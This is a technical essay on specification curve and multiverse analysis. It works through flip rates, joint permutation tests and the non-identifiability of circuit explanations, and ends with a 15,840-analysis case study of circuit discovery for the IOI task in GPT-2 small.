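Sen Sarma and colleagues conclude that the EEG analysis is robust and the fMRI analysis fragile, and they point to fMRI's low signal-to-noise ratio. That is plausible, but the fMRI test was also harder to pass. An fMRI pipeline passed if its table resembled the original pipeline's table more closely than shuffled data did. An EEG pipeline passed if its real data differed from shuffled data, so two EEG pipelines could both pass while disagreeing with each other.

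The EEG choices were also milder. Ten of the levels differ only in how many image sequences the analyst holds out for testing, and none changes the scaling or cleaning of the signal. The fMRI pipelines did vary scaling. All 48 pipelines that outlined the brain region by the overlap of maps from three runs failed. With maps from five runs, 36 of 48 passed, and the 12 failures all used the same type of overall scaling. The curve therefore gives good evidence that these fMRI choices matter, but weaker evidence that EEG is more robust in general.

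Sen Sarma and colleagues then tested claims about neural networks, using only fMRI. Choksi and colleagues had reported in 2022 that networks trained on both images and text match the hippocampus better than networks trained on images or text alone. None of the 52 pipelines significantly supported that claim, and half significantly favoured image-only networks over the combined ones. In the visual region, 13 pipelines found significant differences where the original study had found none. The hippocampus was a difficult test case because noise in the data limited even a perfect model to a score of about 0.10 to 0.15, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 in the other regions.

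The 52 pipelines differed only in how they processed the brain data. They all used one fixed layer from each network and the same measure of difference between images. The result shows that the claim is sensitive to fMRI processing, but not how much it depends on how researchers analyze the network. An interpretability team could use the same design and also vary the network analysis.

Sen Sarma and colleagues also searched for the most robust fMRI pipeline, which they defined as the one with the fewest nonsignificant results among pipelines that differ from it by a single choice. This search can help researchers plan a future study, but the definition favours significant results, so a researcher who adopts the selected pipeline needs new data to test the claim.

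## Plotting, summarising and testing the results

Suppose an analyst claims that one attention head helps GPT-2 small pick the right name on the IOI task. The analyst ablates the head and records the percentage by which the logit gap between the right and wrong names shrinks. The analyst varies the sentence template (three options), the set of unrelated names in the replacement prompts (two) and the sample of prompts (two). In this invented example, the 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications give results from −15 to 41 percent. A negative result means that the gap grew without the head, so the head had been reducing the model's preference for the right name.

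### Building and reading the curve

A specification curve has two panels. The upper panel shows each specification's result as a point, sorted from lowest to highest, ideally with a confidence interval. The lower panel has a row for each level of each axis, with marks showing which specifications used that level. The top row of numbers in the table below stands in for the upper panel.

| Specification | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
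|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap lost (%) | −15 | −12 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 36 | 38 | 41 |
| Template 1 | | | | | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Template 2 | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| Template 3 | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | | | |
| Names A | | ● | ● | | | | ● | ● | | ● | | ● |
| Names B | ● | | | ● | ● | ● | | | ● | | ● | |
| Sample 1 | | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | | | ● | ● |
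| Sample 2 | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | ● | | |

The upper panel shows how far the results spread and whether they cross zero. The lower panel shows which choices go with high or low results. Here the marks for each template form a solid block, while those for names and samples are scattered, so the choice of template affects the results most.

Nettle's textbook chapter *Specification curve analysis* gives a real example of this pattern. A study of 46 people had linked being called a tomboy to the ratio of index to ring finger length. Nettle crossed three measures of this ratio (right hand, left hand, average of both) with two scales and four sets of control variables to get 24 specifications. All eight that used the right hand showed a significant link, and none of the other sixteen did. The scale and the controls made almost no difference. Reporting only that a third of the specifications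 were significant would be accurate, but it would hide that significance depended on the choice of hand measure. The original team had cited earlier research that favoured the right hand, but without a preregistration nobody can tell whether they chose it before seeing the data.

Sometimes a result depends on a combination of levels. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 specifications to test the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The estimates ranged from about 1 fewer death to 12 more. Estimates were negative only with an unusual combination of levels, including an ordinary linear regression, the logarithm of storm damage and no control for the year. Each of those levels also appeared elsewhere on the curve.

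With so many specifications, individual marks become unreadable, so Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, plotted only the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the rest. They also suggest drawing a smooth line for each level to show how common it is among specifications with similar results. About half of the specifications with the lowest hurricane estimates had no control for the year, compared with about a fifth of those near the median.

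The plot also works for categorical conclusions. Mahale orders the conclusions by frequency, so the upper panel becomes a staircase, with each step as wide as the share of specifications that reached that conclusion. The lower panel stays the same, but a solid block in it does not always mean that a level changed the result. In Mahale's plot, one metric fills a long stretch partly because the admission rule discarded far fewer of its specifications than it did for the other metrics.

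### Summaries for numerical results

Three statistics briefly summarise a curve. In the invented case, the median is 25.5 percent, the range is −15 to 41 percent, and 10 of the 12 results (83 percent) have the expected sign.

The median, the range and the share of estimates with the expected sign can each mislead when reported alone. The median depends on how many levels the analyst gave each axis, so a fourth template similar to template 3 would pull it down. The range depends entirely on the two most extreme specifications and can only grow as the analyst adds more. The share with the expected sign does not reflect the size or precision of the estimates. In the hurricane study, 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates (99 percent) had the predicted sign, but only 37 (2 percent) were also statistically significant.

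### Summaries for conclusions

Readers usually want a conclusion rather than a percentage, and many circuit analyses return a set of connections that has no natural median. The analyst therefore needs a claim map, a fixed rule that turns each result into one of a few stated conclusions. For the head, the rule could be:

- "helps" if ablation removes at least 20 percent of the gap
- "opposes" if ablation widens the gap by at least 10 percent
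- "little effect" otherwise

The 12 results then split into 7 "helps", 3 "little effect" and 2 "opposes". The cut-offs are researcher degrees of freedom, so the analyst should fix them before seeing any results. Mahale also wrote the rule as ordinary code, because using a language model to word the conclusions would have added variation of its own.

The modal share is the fraction of specifications that give the most common conclusion, here 7/12, or 0.58. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, give different conclusions:

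$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ is the number that give conclusion $c$. The fraction is the probability that the two agree. For the head,

$$F = 1 - \frac{7\cdot 6 + 3\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 1}{12\cdot 11} = 1 - \frac{50}{132} \approx 0.62.$$

It makes sense to report both numbers, because the same modal share can go with different flip rates. If 7 of 12 specifications agree, the modal share stays at 0.58 whatever the other 5 conclude. The flip rate would be 0.53 if those 5 all reached the same conclusion, and 0.68 if each reached a different one.

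The maximum flip rate depends on the number of conclusions, $k$. Mahale gives it as $1 - 1/k$, which is accurate when there are thousands of specifications. For a small multiverse, the formula above has a slightly higher maximum, $\frac{N}{N-1}(1 - 1/k)$. With 12 specifications and three conclusions, the maximum is 0.73, so a flip rate of 0.62 is close to it. A finer claim map can raise the flip rate but never lower it. If the analyst merged "little effect" and "opposes" into "does not help", the flip rate would fall from 0.62 to 0.53 with no change in the evidence.

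The flip rate also gives every disagreement equal weight. "Helps" and "opposes" contradict each other, while "helps" and "little effect" may come from results of 24 and 8 percent. The full counts should therefore accompany the flip rate.

To find out how much one axis contributes, the analyst can compare only specifications that share a level of it. Mahale's within-group form of the flip rate averages the flip rates of the separate groups, weighted by how many pairs each group contains:

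$$F_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_g P_g F_g}{\sum_g P_g},$$

where $F_g$ is the flip rate inside group $g$, and $P_g$ is the number of ordered pairs of specifications in that group. A group of four has 4 × 3 = 12 such pairs. If the groups are the three templates, the conclusions split as follows:

| | Helps | Little effect | Opposes | Agreeing ordered pairs | All ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
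| Template 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Template 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Template 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

Altogether, 22 of the 36 pairs agree, so the within-group flip rate is 1 − 22/36, or 0.39. Standardising the template would therefore remove more than a third of the disagreement. Standardising the replacement names would not help, since the flip rate within the two sets of names is 0.67, slightly higher than the original 0.62. The rate rises because fixing an unimportant axis removes the pairs that differ only on that axis, and those pairs mostly agree.

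Mahale puts a confidence interval around the flip rate by resampling the specifications 10,000 times. The resampling has to draw specifications rather than pairs because each specification belongs to many pairs. This method fails when groups are very small, since a resample often contains the same specification twice, and a specification always agrees with itself. Mahale found the intervals unusable for groups of two to five, so the template groups above should not have them. Even a valid interval describes only this set of specifications. To learn how the flip rate would change with new prompts, the analyst has to resample the prompts and rerun the whole multiverse.

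### Testing the whole curve

Even if no effect exists, a curve can lean strongly to one side by chance. The specifications all analyse the same data, often with only a small change between them, so one unusual storm can make hundreds of them significant together. A large number of significant results is therefore not proof of an effect. At the usual 5 percent level, 1,728 tests on noise should give about 86 false positives on average, but a single dataset can give many more because the tests are not independent.

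Simonsohn and colleagues' joint test keeps this dependence. Hurricane names are close to randomly assigned, so for the hurricane study they could proceed as follows:

1. Shuffle the names among the storms and leave everything else unchanged. Any real link between names and deaths is now gone.
2. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data.
3. Reduce the resulting curve to one number, such as the count of significant results in the majority direction.
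4. Repeat this 500 times, and find how often the shuffled data give a number at least as extreme as the real data.

The real data gave 37 significant results. Of the 500 shuffled data sets, 425 gave at least that many (p = 425/500 = 0.85), so the real curve looked like one that chance would ordinarily produce.

The 2015 paper used three such numbers and also applied them to an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious CVs under different names:

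| Claim | Median effect | Results with the predicted sign | Predicted sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names mean more deaths | 1.63 deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Distinctively Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 points (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Black names benefit less from a better CV | 2.0 points (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

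The callback result shows how strongly specifications can depend on one another. If the 90 specifications were independent, the chance of all of them sharing a sign would be practically zero, but the joint test gives p = 0.125. Because Simonsohn and colleagues count exact ties as half, this p-value means that all 90 estimates had the same sign in about a quarter of the shuffled data sets. The claim about better CVs passes on the median but not on the other two statistics, so an analyst should choose the test statistic in advance.

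The 2020 version drops the share with the predicted sign and adds Stouffer's Z, which combines the p-values of all the specifications. Each p-value becomes a standard normal score $z_k$, and for $K$ specifications

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k.$$

If the tests were independent and there were no effect, Z would lie between about −2 and 2 in 95 percent of cases. specr's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to a software package for these analyses, includes a case with 24 specifications where the corresponding range is about −7 to 7. The guide also reports a Z of −5.32 after shuffling the outcome so that no effect remained. Assuming independence, the probability of a score that extreme would be about one in ten million, whereas the joint test gives p = 0.128.

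Shuffling does not work for observational data, because the variable of interest may be correlated with the other variables in the data set. The analyst instead removes the estimated effect from the outcome. If specification $k$ estimates a slope $b_k$ for the variable $x_k$, its new outcome is $y_k^* = y_k - b_k x_k$, which makes the estimated effect exactly zero. The analyst then draws rows with replacement and refits every specification on those same rows. Repeating this many times shows what specification curves look like when there is no effect. The specr implementation requires models that are linear in the outcome, which rules out logistic regression.

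### Objections to the test

The joint test works well even when the specifications make a wrong assumption about the spread of the data. In a simulation by Simonsohn and colleagues, five such regressions each gave false positives more than 40 percent of the time, while the joint test over all five kept the rate at or just above 5 percent. Resampling corrects the error because the shuffled or resampled data have the same unusual spread.

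A joint test does not correct a biased estimate. If some specifications leave out an important control variable, they can show a strong association even when the variable of interest has no causal effect. A significant joint test is then correct about the association, but a reader may take it as support for the causal claim. Semken and Rossell (2022) warn that this kind of inference can create severe bias and false positives when it adjusts wrongly for control variables, and argue that it can also hide real differences between effects. They blame it for an influential study's conclusion that technology use has no relevant association with teenagers' well-being.

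The test's null hypothesis is that the effect is zero in every specification, so rejecting it implies only that at least one specification has an effect, without identifying which. Rohrer and colleagues, citing work by Artner, question whether this hypothesis is sensible and whether it matches how researchers read the result. The developers of specr long hesitated to include the test. They worry that analysts will apply it to specifications that are not truly interchangeable, a use the developers consider futile.

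Rejecting the null hypothesis of exactly zero effect is especially weak evidence that a neural network component matters. Many components have some small effect on the output, and an analyst can run thousands of prompts to detect it, so the test may reject the null for an attention head that hardly matters. The size of the effect and whether it stays above a useful threshold are more informative.

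### Choosing a null for a network

The right comparison depends on the claim. For a probe that predicts whether a subject is singular or plural, the analyst can shuffle the labels among the prompts and refit the probe under every specification. Each specification must receive the same shuffled labels, as in the hurricane test, to preserve the dependence between specifications. The shuffle is valid only among prompts that could equally well have had either label. If one template contains mostly plural subjects, the analyst should shuffle within each template.

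For a circuit, random circuits with the same number of connections are often a better comparison. They show how much of the agreement between specifications comes from circuit size and the claim map alone. In the graph Mahale uses, a random circuit of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 heads and MLPs, so the claim map gives every such circuit the same conclusion. Pooling circuits of all sizes can therefore make random circuits seem more consistent than discovered ones. Comparing only circuits of equal size avoids this.

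Random circuits are also a fairly easy baseline to beat, because a search method tends to favour certain connections whatever the prompt. Sheng and Fu therefore used a baseline that also took the connection scores into account. If the analyst draws a new random circuit for every specification, near-duplicate specifications will have unrelated random circuits, and the real circuits may look more stable only because several specifications are almost the same analysis.

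### The illusion of probability

Even with these tests, the most frequent conclusion is not necessarily the most probable. Hall, Liu and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports* that plots of how often each result occurs create an "illusion of probability". Rohrer and colleagues explain that some specifications may be more likely to be correct than others, and that dependence between specifications can make the results look more certain than they are.

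In the invented case, "helps" is the most common conclusion, with 7 of 12. Suppose the analyst adds three templates that differ from template 3 only in punctuation and give the same results. The counts become 7 "helps", 9 "little effect" and 8 "opposes". The most common conclusion is now "little effect", although the analyst has learned almost nothing new about the head.

Hall and colleagues instead read the multiverse as a list of possible answers. A conclusion remains possible if even one justified specification leads to it. For the head, all three conclusions stay on the list. For the hurricanes, the list runs from about 1 fewer death to 12 more. Near-copies do not affect this reading, because repeating a specification does not lengthen the list.

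But under this reading, a single poor specification can add an answer that nobody should take seriously, so the rule for admitting specifications matters even more than it does for a median. Rohrer and colleagues also admit that the reading is unattractive to authors, since journals value papers that confirm something. Each result on the list still has ordinary estimation error, which the analyst should show separately.

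The list of answers is more useful when it includes the conditions under which each one holds. "The head helps with template 1, usually helps with template 2, and does not help with template 3" is more informative than either "58 percent of specifications show that it helps" or "the answer could be anything". An analyst who wants a probability has to weight each specification by its plausibility and defend those weights. Counting specifications gives them all equal weight without justifying that choice.

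### When several explanations are correct

A wide spread can come from noise in the sample of prompts or from specifications that correspond to different questions. It can also arise because several explanations fit the evidence equally well, even with unlimited data. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable.

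The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Several algorithms can do this. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could separately detect the case where only the first input is 1 and the case where only the second is.

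Méloux and colleagues tested the two usual ways of finding an explanation. In the one that starts with the circuit, they ran every possible subnetwork alone and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 consistent labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

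The other way starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. They searched for groups of neurons that could carry out each intermediate step of two XOR algorithms. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked that the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, not counting any that a larger match already covered, and each algorithm had some. Passing a strict causal test therefore did not settle which algorithm the network used or where.

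As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. The follow-up study *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks, and found that training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly linked to uniqueness.

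These counts probably overstate how many explanations differ in an interesting way. A perfect circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a second circuit, and so does the whole network. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove such cases, but Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that having one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

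There is little evidence from larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits, but they searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons or fewer each. The result shows that the problem can occur with real images. It is weak evidence about language models, where an exhaustive search is impossible. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but think someone would have to demonstrate it.

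If several explanations really are equally good, more prompts will not reduce the disagreement. The analyst can accept any explanation that predicts and controls the behaviour well enough for the purpose, or add a stricter criterion, such as a causal reason for excluding each component left out. A coarser claim may also hold for all of them. For example, Makou and colleagues found that different circuits for copying performed largely the same computation.

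### Finding the cause of a wide spread

The three causes respond to different checks:

| Cause | Check | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Repeat one specification on fresh prompts, then on many more prompts | Repeats differ about as much as specifications do, and the spread shrinks with more prompts |
| Different questions | With large samples, hold each axis fixed in turn, then compare what its levels measure | Results agree within a level but still differ between levels |
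| Non-identifiability | With the question fixed, test each rival explanation on the same new prompts with the same interventions | All the rivals pass, yet they remain incompatible |

Sampling noise is the easiest to rule out. In the invented case, template 3 with names B gave 6 percent on one sample of prompts and −15 percent on the other, so changing only the sample moved the result by 21 points. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard error. With a larger sample, the template 3 results might be close to zero and the "opposes" conclusion might disappear.

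The difference between templates, whose average results are 37, 22 and −4.5 percent, is less likely to be noise. If it persists in larger samples, the analyst should check whether the templates give the model different tasks. For example, if the right name comes second in template 1 and first in template 3, the analyst can swap the name order in both. If the head now helps with template 3 and not with template 1, it copies the second name, and the original multiverse mixed two questions. The within-group flip rate can suggest that the template matters, but only an experiment like this can show why. A large effect of one axis could also mean that one of its levels is a worse measurement.

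Non-identifiability becomes a serious candidate only when specifications return whole circuits or algorithms and the rivals all perform the task well. When circuits perform poorly, it helps to check whether they fail on the same prompts. Raw agreement is a poor guide. If two unrelated circuits are each right on 60 percent of prompts, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

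$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

For these circuits, 52 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0, and 90 percent gives 0.79. Mahale uses this measure to check whether circuits that look different are interchangeable in practice. A kappa near zero suggests that they are not, and that the search has found different partial circuits rather than several complete explanations. If both circuits are right on almost every prompt, they make too few errors for kappa to be informative, and the analyst needs an intervention such as the transfer test Makou and colleagues used.

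## A worked case with 15,840 analyses of one GPT-2 behaviour

Mahale used the flip rate and the modal share to test whether two competent analysts who study the same model with the same software, but choose different defensible settings, reach the same conclusion about how it works. The question comes from the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". A provider might offer a circuit as part of its description of that logic, but an auditor could not rely on the circuit if a second analyst would have filed something incompatible.

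Mahale tested this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. *CircuitKIT* describes IOI as the most-replicated task in circuit discovery, so if circuit claims are stable on any task, they should be stable on this one.

### Building the grid

The grid has seven axes: the discovery objective (the quantity the search uses to score connections), the ablation method, the type of corrupted prompt, the prompt variant, the random seed, the metric and the threshold. Mahale took every level from a published implementation and ran the searches with the software library that Miller and colleagues released.

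1. There are seven ablation methods and four types of corrupted prompt, but two of the methods never use a corrupted prompt. Crossing those two with the four types would only produce duplicates, so the number of pairs is 5 × 4 + 2 = 22.
2. Seven objectives, 22 pairs, two prompt variants and five seeds make 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 search runs.
3. Four metrics and three thresholds then determine how large a circuit to keep from each run, which makes 1,540 × 4 × 3 = 18,480 specifications.
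4. One objective crashed in all 220 of its runs because of an error in the library's code. Mahale left the error in place, since the library was part of what the study tested. That removed 220 × 12 = 2,640 specifications and left 15,840.
5. For 8,279 of these (52 percent), no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each gave a conclusion.

The library also limits the grid. For example, it does not include Li and Janson's optimal ablation. Mahale therefore calls the measured flip rate a lower bound for the full set of defensible choices. This isn't quite right, because adding specifications can lower the flip rate if the new ones mostly agree with the most common conclusion, though it can never shorten the list of conclusions.

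The discards in the last step fell very unevenly on the four metrics, each of which began with 3,960 specifications:

| Metric | What it measures | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | How much of the behaviour disappears without the circuit | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | How far the output distribution moves | 1,467 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | The gap between the right and wrong names | 1,270 | 67.9% |
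| Sufficiency | How much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces alone | 877 | 77.9% |

Mahale noticed this imbalance in a trial of six runs and disclosed it before finalizing the analysis plan. Comprehensiveness still accounts for 52 percent of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25 percent.

The imbalance matters because comprehensiveness tests whether removing a circuit damages the behaviour, while sufficiency tests whether the circuit can reproduce the behaviour alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers often require both necessity and sufficiency before they call a circuit faithful. A circuit can do well on one test and badly on the other. Glassbox, a toolkit that Mahale also wrote, lists a sufficiency of 1.00 and a comprehensiveness of only 0.22 for the 26-head IOI circuit. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms,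 the metric is a non-equivalent choice. Pooling the metrics makes sense for an auditor who wants to know what different analysts might have reported, but not for a researcher who wants one estimate of how the model works.

### Turning circuits into statements

The claim map produces two kinds of statement, one for the person who oversees the system and one for a person affected by its decisions. The overseer's statement comes in three levels of detail:

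- The coarse version names the group of layers that dominates the circuit: early, middle or late.
- The medium version adds the circuit's size class: sparse, moderate or distributed.
- The fine version adds which parts of the prompt matter most.

The statement for an affected person begins with the prompt instead, because the Act gives that person a right to an explanation of the decision. The main results use the overseer's medium version.

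Mahale set the boundaries between size classes by a rule fixed in advance, which guards against choosing them to make the conclusions disagree. Nine other ways of dividing the circuits by size gave flip rates between 0.70 and 0.77, four of them higher than the original 0.73. Leaving size out of the statement lowers the rate to 0.57.

Mahale fixed the decision thresholds on 6 August 2026, put a timestamped plan in a public repository before the main runs began, and published the paper on 12 August. The plan included two draft abstracts, one for each direction the results might take. It also set three tests:

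| Preregistered test | Result |
|---|---|
| The flip rate exceeds 0.20, with its whole confidence interval above that value | Passed: 0.732 (0.725 to 0.738) |
| The flip rate is indistinguishable from that of random circuits of the same sizes | Failed: 0.732 against 0.677 |
| Conclusions disagree more often than the circuits' answers do, by more than 0.10 | Passed: a gap of 0.334 |

The plan prevented changes to these tests after the results came in, but it did not ensure that the tests were well chosen. The second and third results both change when circuit size is held fixed.

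### Early layers or late layers

With nine possible conclusions, the flip rate could not have gone much above 0.89, so 0.73 is a high value. The 7,561 specifications split as follows:

| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 477 | 36 | 3,107 | 3,620 |
| Middle | 269 | 283 | 90 | 642 |
| Late | 2,153 | 657 | 489 | 3,299 |

Among the 7,561 specifications that give a conclusion, the most common conclusion is a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1 percent), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5 percent). If two analysts each draw one of these specifications at random, there is a 42 percent chance that one will name the early layers and the other the late layers. Many of the full 15,840 specifications give no conclusion, and only 6 percent of all pairs both give a conclusion and agree on it.

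Mahale says that the two most common conclusions contradict each other. That is fair for a regulatory file, since the early and late layers can't both dominate. It is less clear that the conclusions are conflicting accounts of how GPT-2 small does the task. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* summarises the published IOI circuit as a mechanism that detects the repeated name, suppresses it, and copies the other name to the output. One search could identify mainly the beginning of that process and another mainly the end, in which case both would have found parts of the same mechanism.

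Specifications still disagree when the statements are simpler. The coarsest statement for an affected person has only two possible conclusions, and two specifications disagree on it 39.5 percent of the time.

### Standardising one choice

A regulator might try to remove the disagreement by prescribing one of the settings. Mahale estimated how much this would help using the within-group flip rate, which compares only specifications that use the same option for that setting.

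| Axis fixed | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Ablation method | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Discovery objective | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Threshold | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Corrupted prompts | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Prompt variant | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Seed | 0.731 | 0.001 |

No single standard comes close to solving the problem. Standardising the metric helps most, but the resulting flip rate of 0.594 mainly reflects comprehensiveness. So many comprehensiveness specifications survived that they make up 77 percent of the pairs that share a metric. The flip rate could be quite different if a regulator prescribed sufficiency instead.

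The figure shows that giving all analysts the same seed, which determines the sample of prompts, would hardly reduce their disagreement. Mahale concludes that random seeds are not the problem, but the figure does not show how often changing *only* the seed would change the conclusion, because it compares specifications that share a seed but can differ in everything else. If each combination of specification and seed produced a random conclusion, sharing a seed would not reduce disagreement either, yet changing the seed could change any specification's conclusion. When Méloux and colleagues varied only the sample of prompts, the connections in their IOI circuits for GPT-2 small changed considerably.

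Mahale also measured which choices affect circuit structure, using the logarithm of circuit size. The particular combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts explained 78.8 percent of the variance. The ablation method alone explained 4.4 percent, the threshold 4.1 percent and the metric only 0.7 percent. The choice that matters most for the conclusion therefore has almost no effect of its own on size.

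This can happen because a conclusion is much coarser than a measurement of size. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same conclusion, despite the twofold difference in size. The conclusion also depends on which layers dominate, which can differ between two circuits of the same size. Discarding specifications may also contribute. If some ablation methods rarely yield a sufficient circuit, the specifications that remain under each metric will come from different mixes of methods, so fixing the metric will partly fix the method too.

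Mahale warns that a regulator who looked only at structure would standardise the ablation method and remove almost none of the disagreement. But the large effect on structure comes from the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts, and the table fixes each separately. A fairer test would fix one of the 22 pairs and measure how much disagreement remains. Until someone reports that figure, the results show that standardising either choice alone does little, but not whether standardising both would do more.

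### How circuit size distorts the averages

Each analysis uses its metric and threshold to select one of ten circuit sizes, from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, so size is a result of the analysis rather than an axis of the grid. The selected sizes cluster at the extremes, with a third of the circuits having 10 connections and 27 percent having 10,000.

| Connections | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
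|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell from 73 percent to 27 percent, a much larger drop than fixing any axis produced. By the same counts, two circuits of different sizes lead to different conclusions 85 percent of the time, partly because the statement mentions size. If the statement names only the dominant layers, the flip rates are still 27 percent for circuits of the same size and 65 percent for circuits of different sizes. Much of the disagreement in the pooled figure of 73 percent therefore comes from comparing very small circuits with very large ones.

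The lower figure of 0.27 is also an average. It weights each size by its number of pairs, so it mostly combines a flip rate of 0.45 for circuits of 10 connections with a rate of zero for circuits of 10,000. Without the two largest sizes, the rate for circuits of equal size is 0.45. This is the relevant figure for an analyst who expects to report a circuit of moderate size, since the flip rate is at least 0.34 at every size up to 2,000.

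The zeros may reflect the claim map more than GPT-2. A circuit of 10,000 connections probably includes nearly every head and MLP in the model. If the early, middle and late groups contain the same number of layers, such a circuit has about as many components in each, and the dominant group could depend on how the code breaks ties. Mahale does not state the rule. At these sizes, even random circuits all lead to a single conclusion. The two largest sizes account for 2,692 of the 3,107 specifications behind the most common conclusion, so "early layers" might lead partly because of a tie-breaking rule, as the shared heads did in Sheng and Fu's comparison. Publishing the number of components in each group for every circuit would settle this.

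With size held fixed, discovered circuits are more stable than random ones, with a flip rate of 0.27 against 0.42. With all sizes pooled, discovered circuits have the higher flip rate, 0.73 against 0.68. Mahale treats this reversal as an artefact of the largest random circuits, which always agree.

The result behind that average varies with circuit size. Discovered circuits are more stable than random ones at all five sizes up to 200 connections, less stable from 500 to 2,000, and equally stable above that. The overall advantage comes mostly from the circuits with 10 connections, which supply more than half of the pairs. At that size, the comparison is informative because random circuits can lead to several conclusions. From 500 connections upwards, it provides little information because the claim map assigns nearly all random circuits the same conclusion.

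The overlap between circuits needs the same caution. Mahale calls the circuits nearly disjoint because the median pair shares only 4 percent of its connections. But in 47 percent of pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, so their Jaccard overlap can't exceed 4 percent. Differences in size alone would therefore make the median almost this low. Comparing circuits of the same size would better test whether analysts find different connections.

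### Different mechanisms or failed circuits

Circuits with different connections might still do the same computation, as Makou and colleagues found for copying. To test this, Mahale compared which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on 60 percent of prompts, meaning both were right or both were wrong. Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, so chance accounts for nearly all of that agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so the disagreement cannot come from describing one mechanism in different ways.

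The low kappa between the smallest circuits has a simpler explanation. Their accuracy was about 51 percent, close to what guessing between two names would give. Two sets of random guesses would also agree about half the time, with a kappa of zero. A low kappa between two circuits that cannot do the task therefore reflects their failure and is not evidence that they use different mechanisms.

Ten connections are very few for this task. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy and colleagues counted 1,041 connections in their version of the published IOI circuit, which preserved a logit gap of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. Similar search methods can find working circuits when allowed to keep more connections. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested IOI circuits of the same size as a reference circuit. Those found by edge attribution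 patching gave the full model's answer on 90 percent of new prompts, and those found by its integrated-gradients version did so on 98 percent.

The choice of metric probably explains why the multiverse includes circuits that can't do the task. A circuit scores well on comprehensiveness if removing it damages the behaviour. Removing ten important connections may be enough to spoil the answer, even though those ten could never produce it alone. Requiring each circuit to perform the task would have excluded such circuits, but it would also have discarded even more of the grid.

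The larger circuits are a better test of the mechanisms because their accuracy reaches 95 percent. Two such circuits would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of prompts by chance. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, so the circuits almost never made their few mistakes on the same prompts. This is surprising because each circuit contains nearly a third of the same network, so a prompt that is difficult for one should be difficult for the other.

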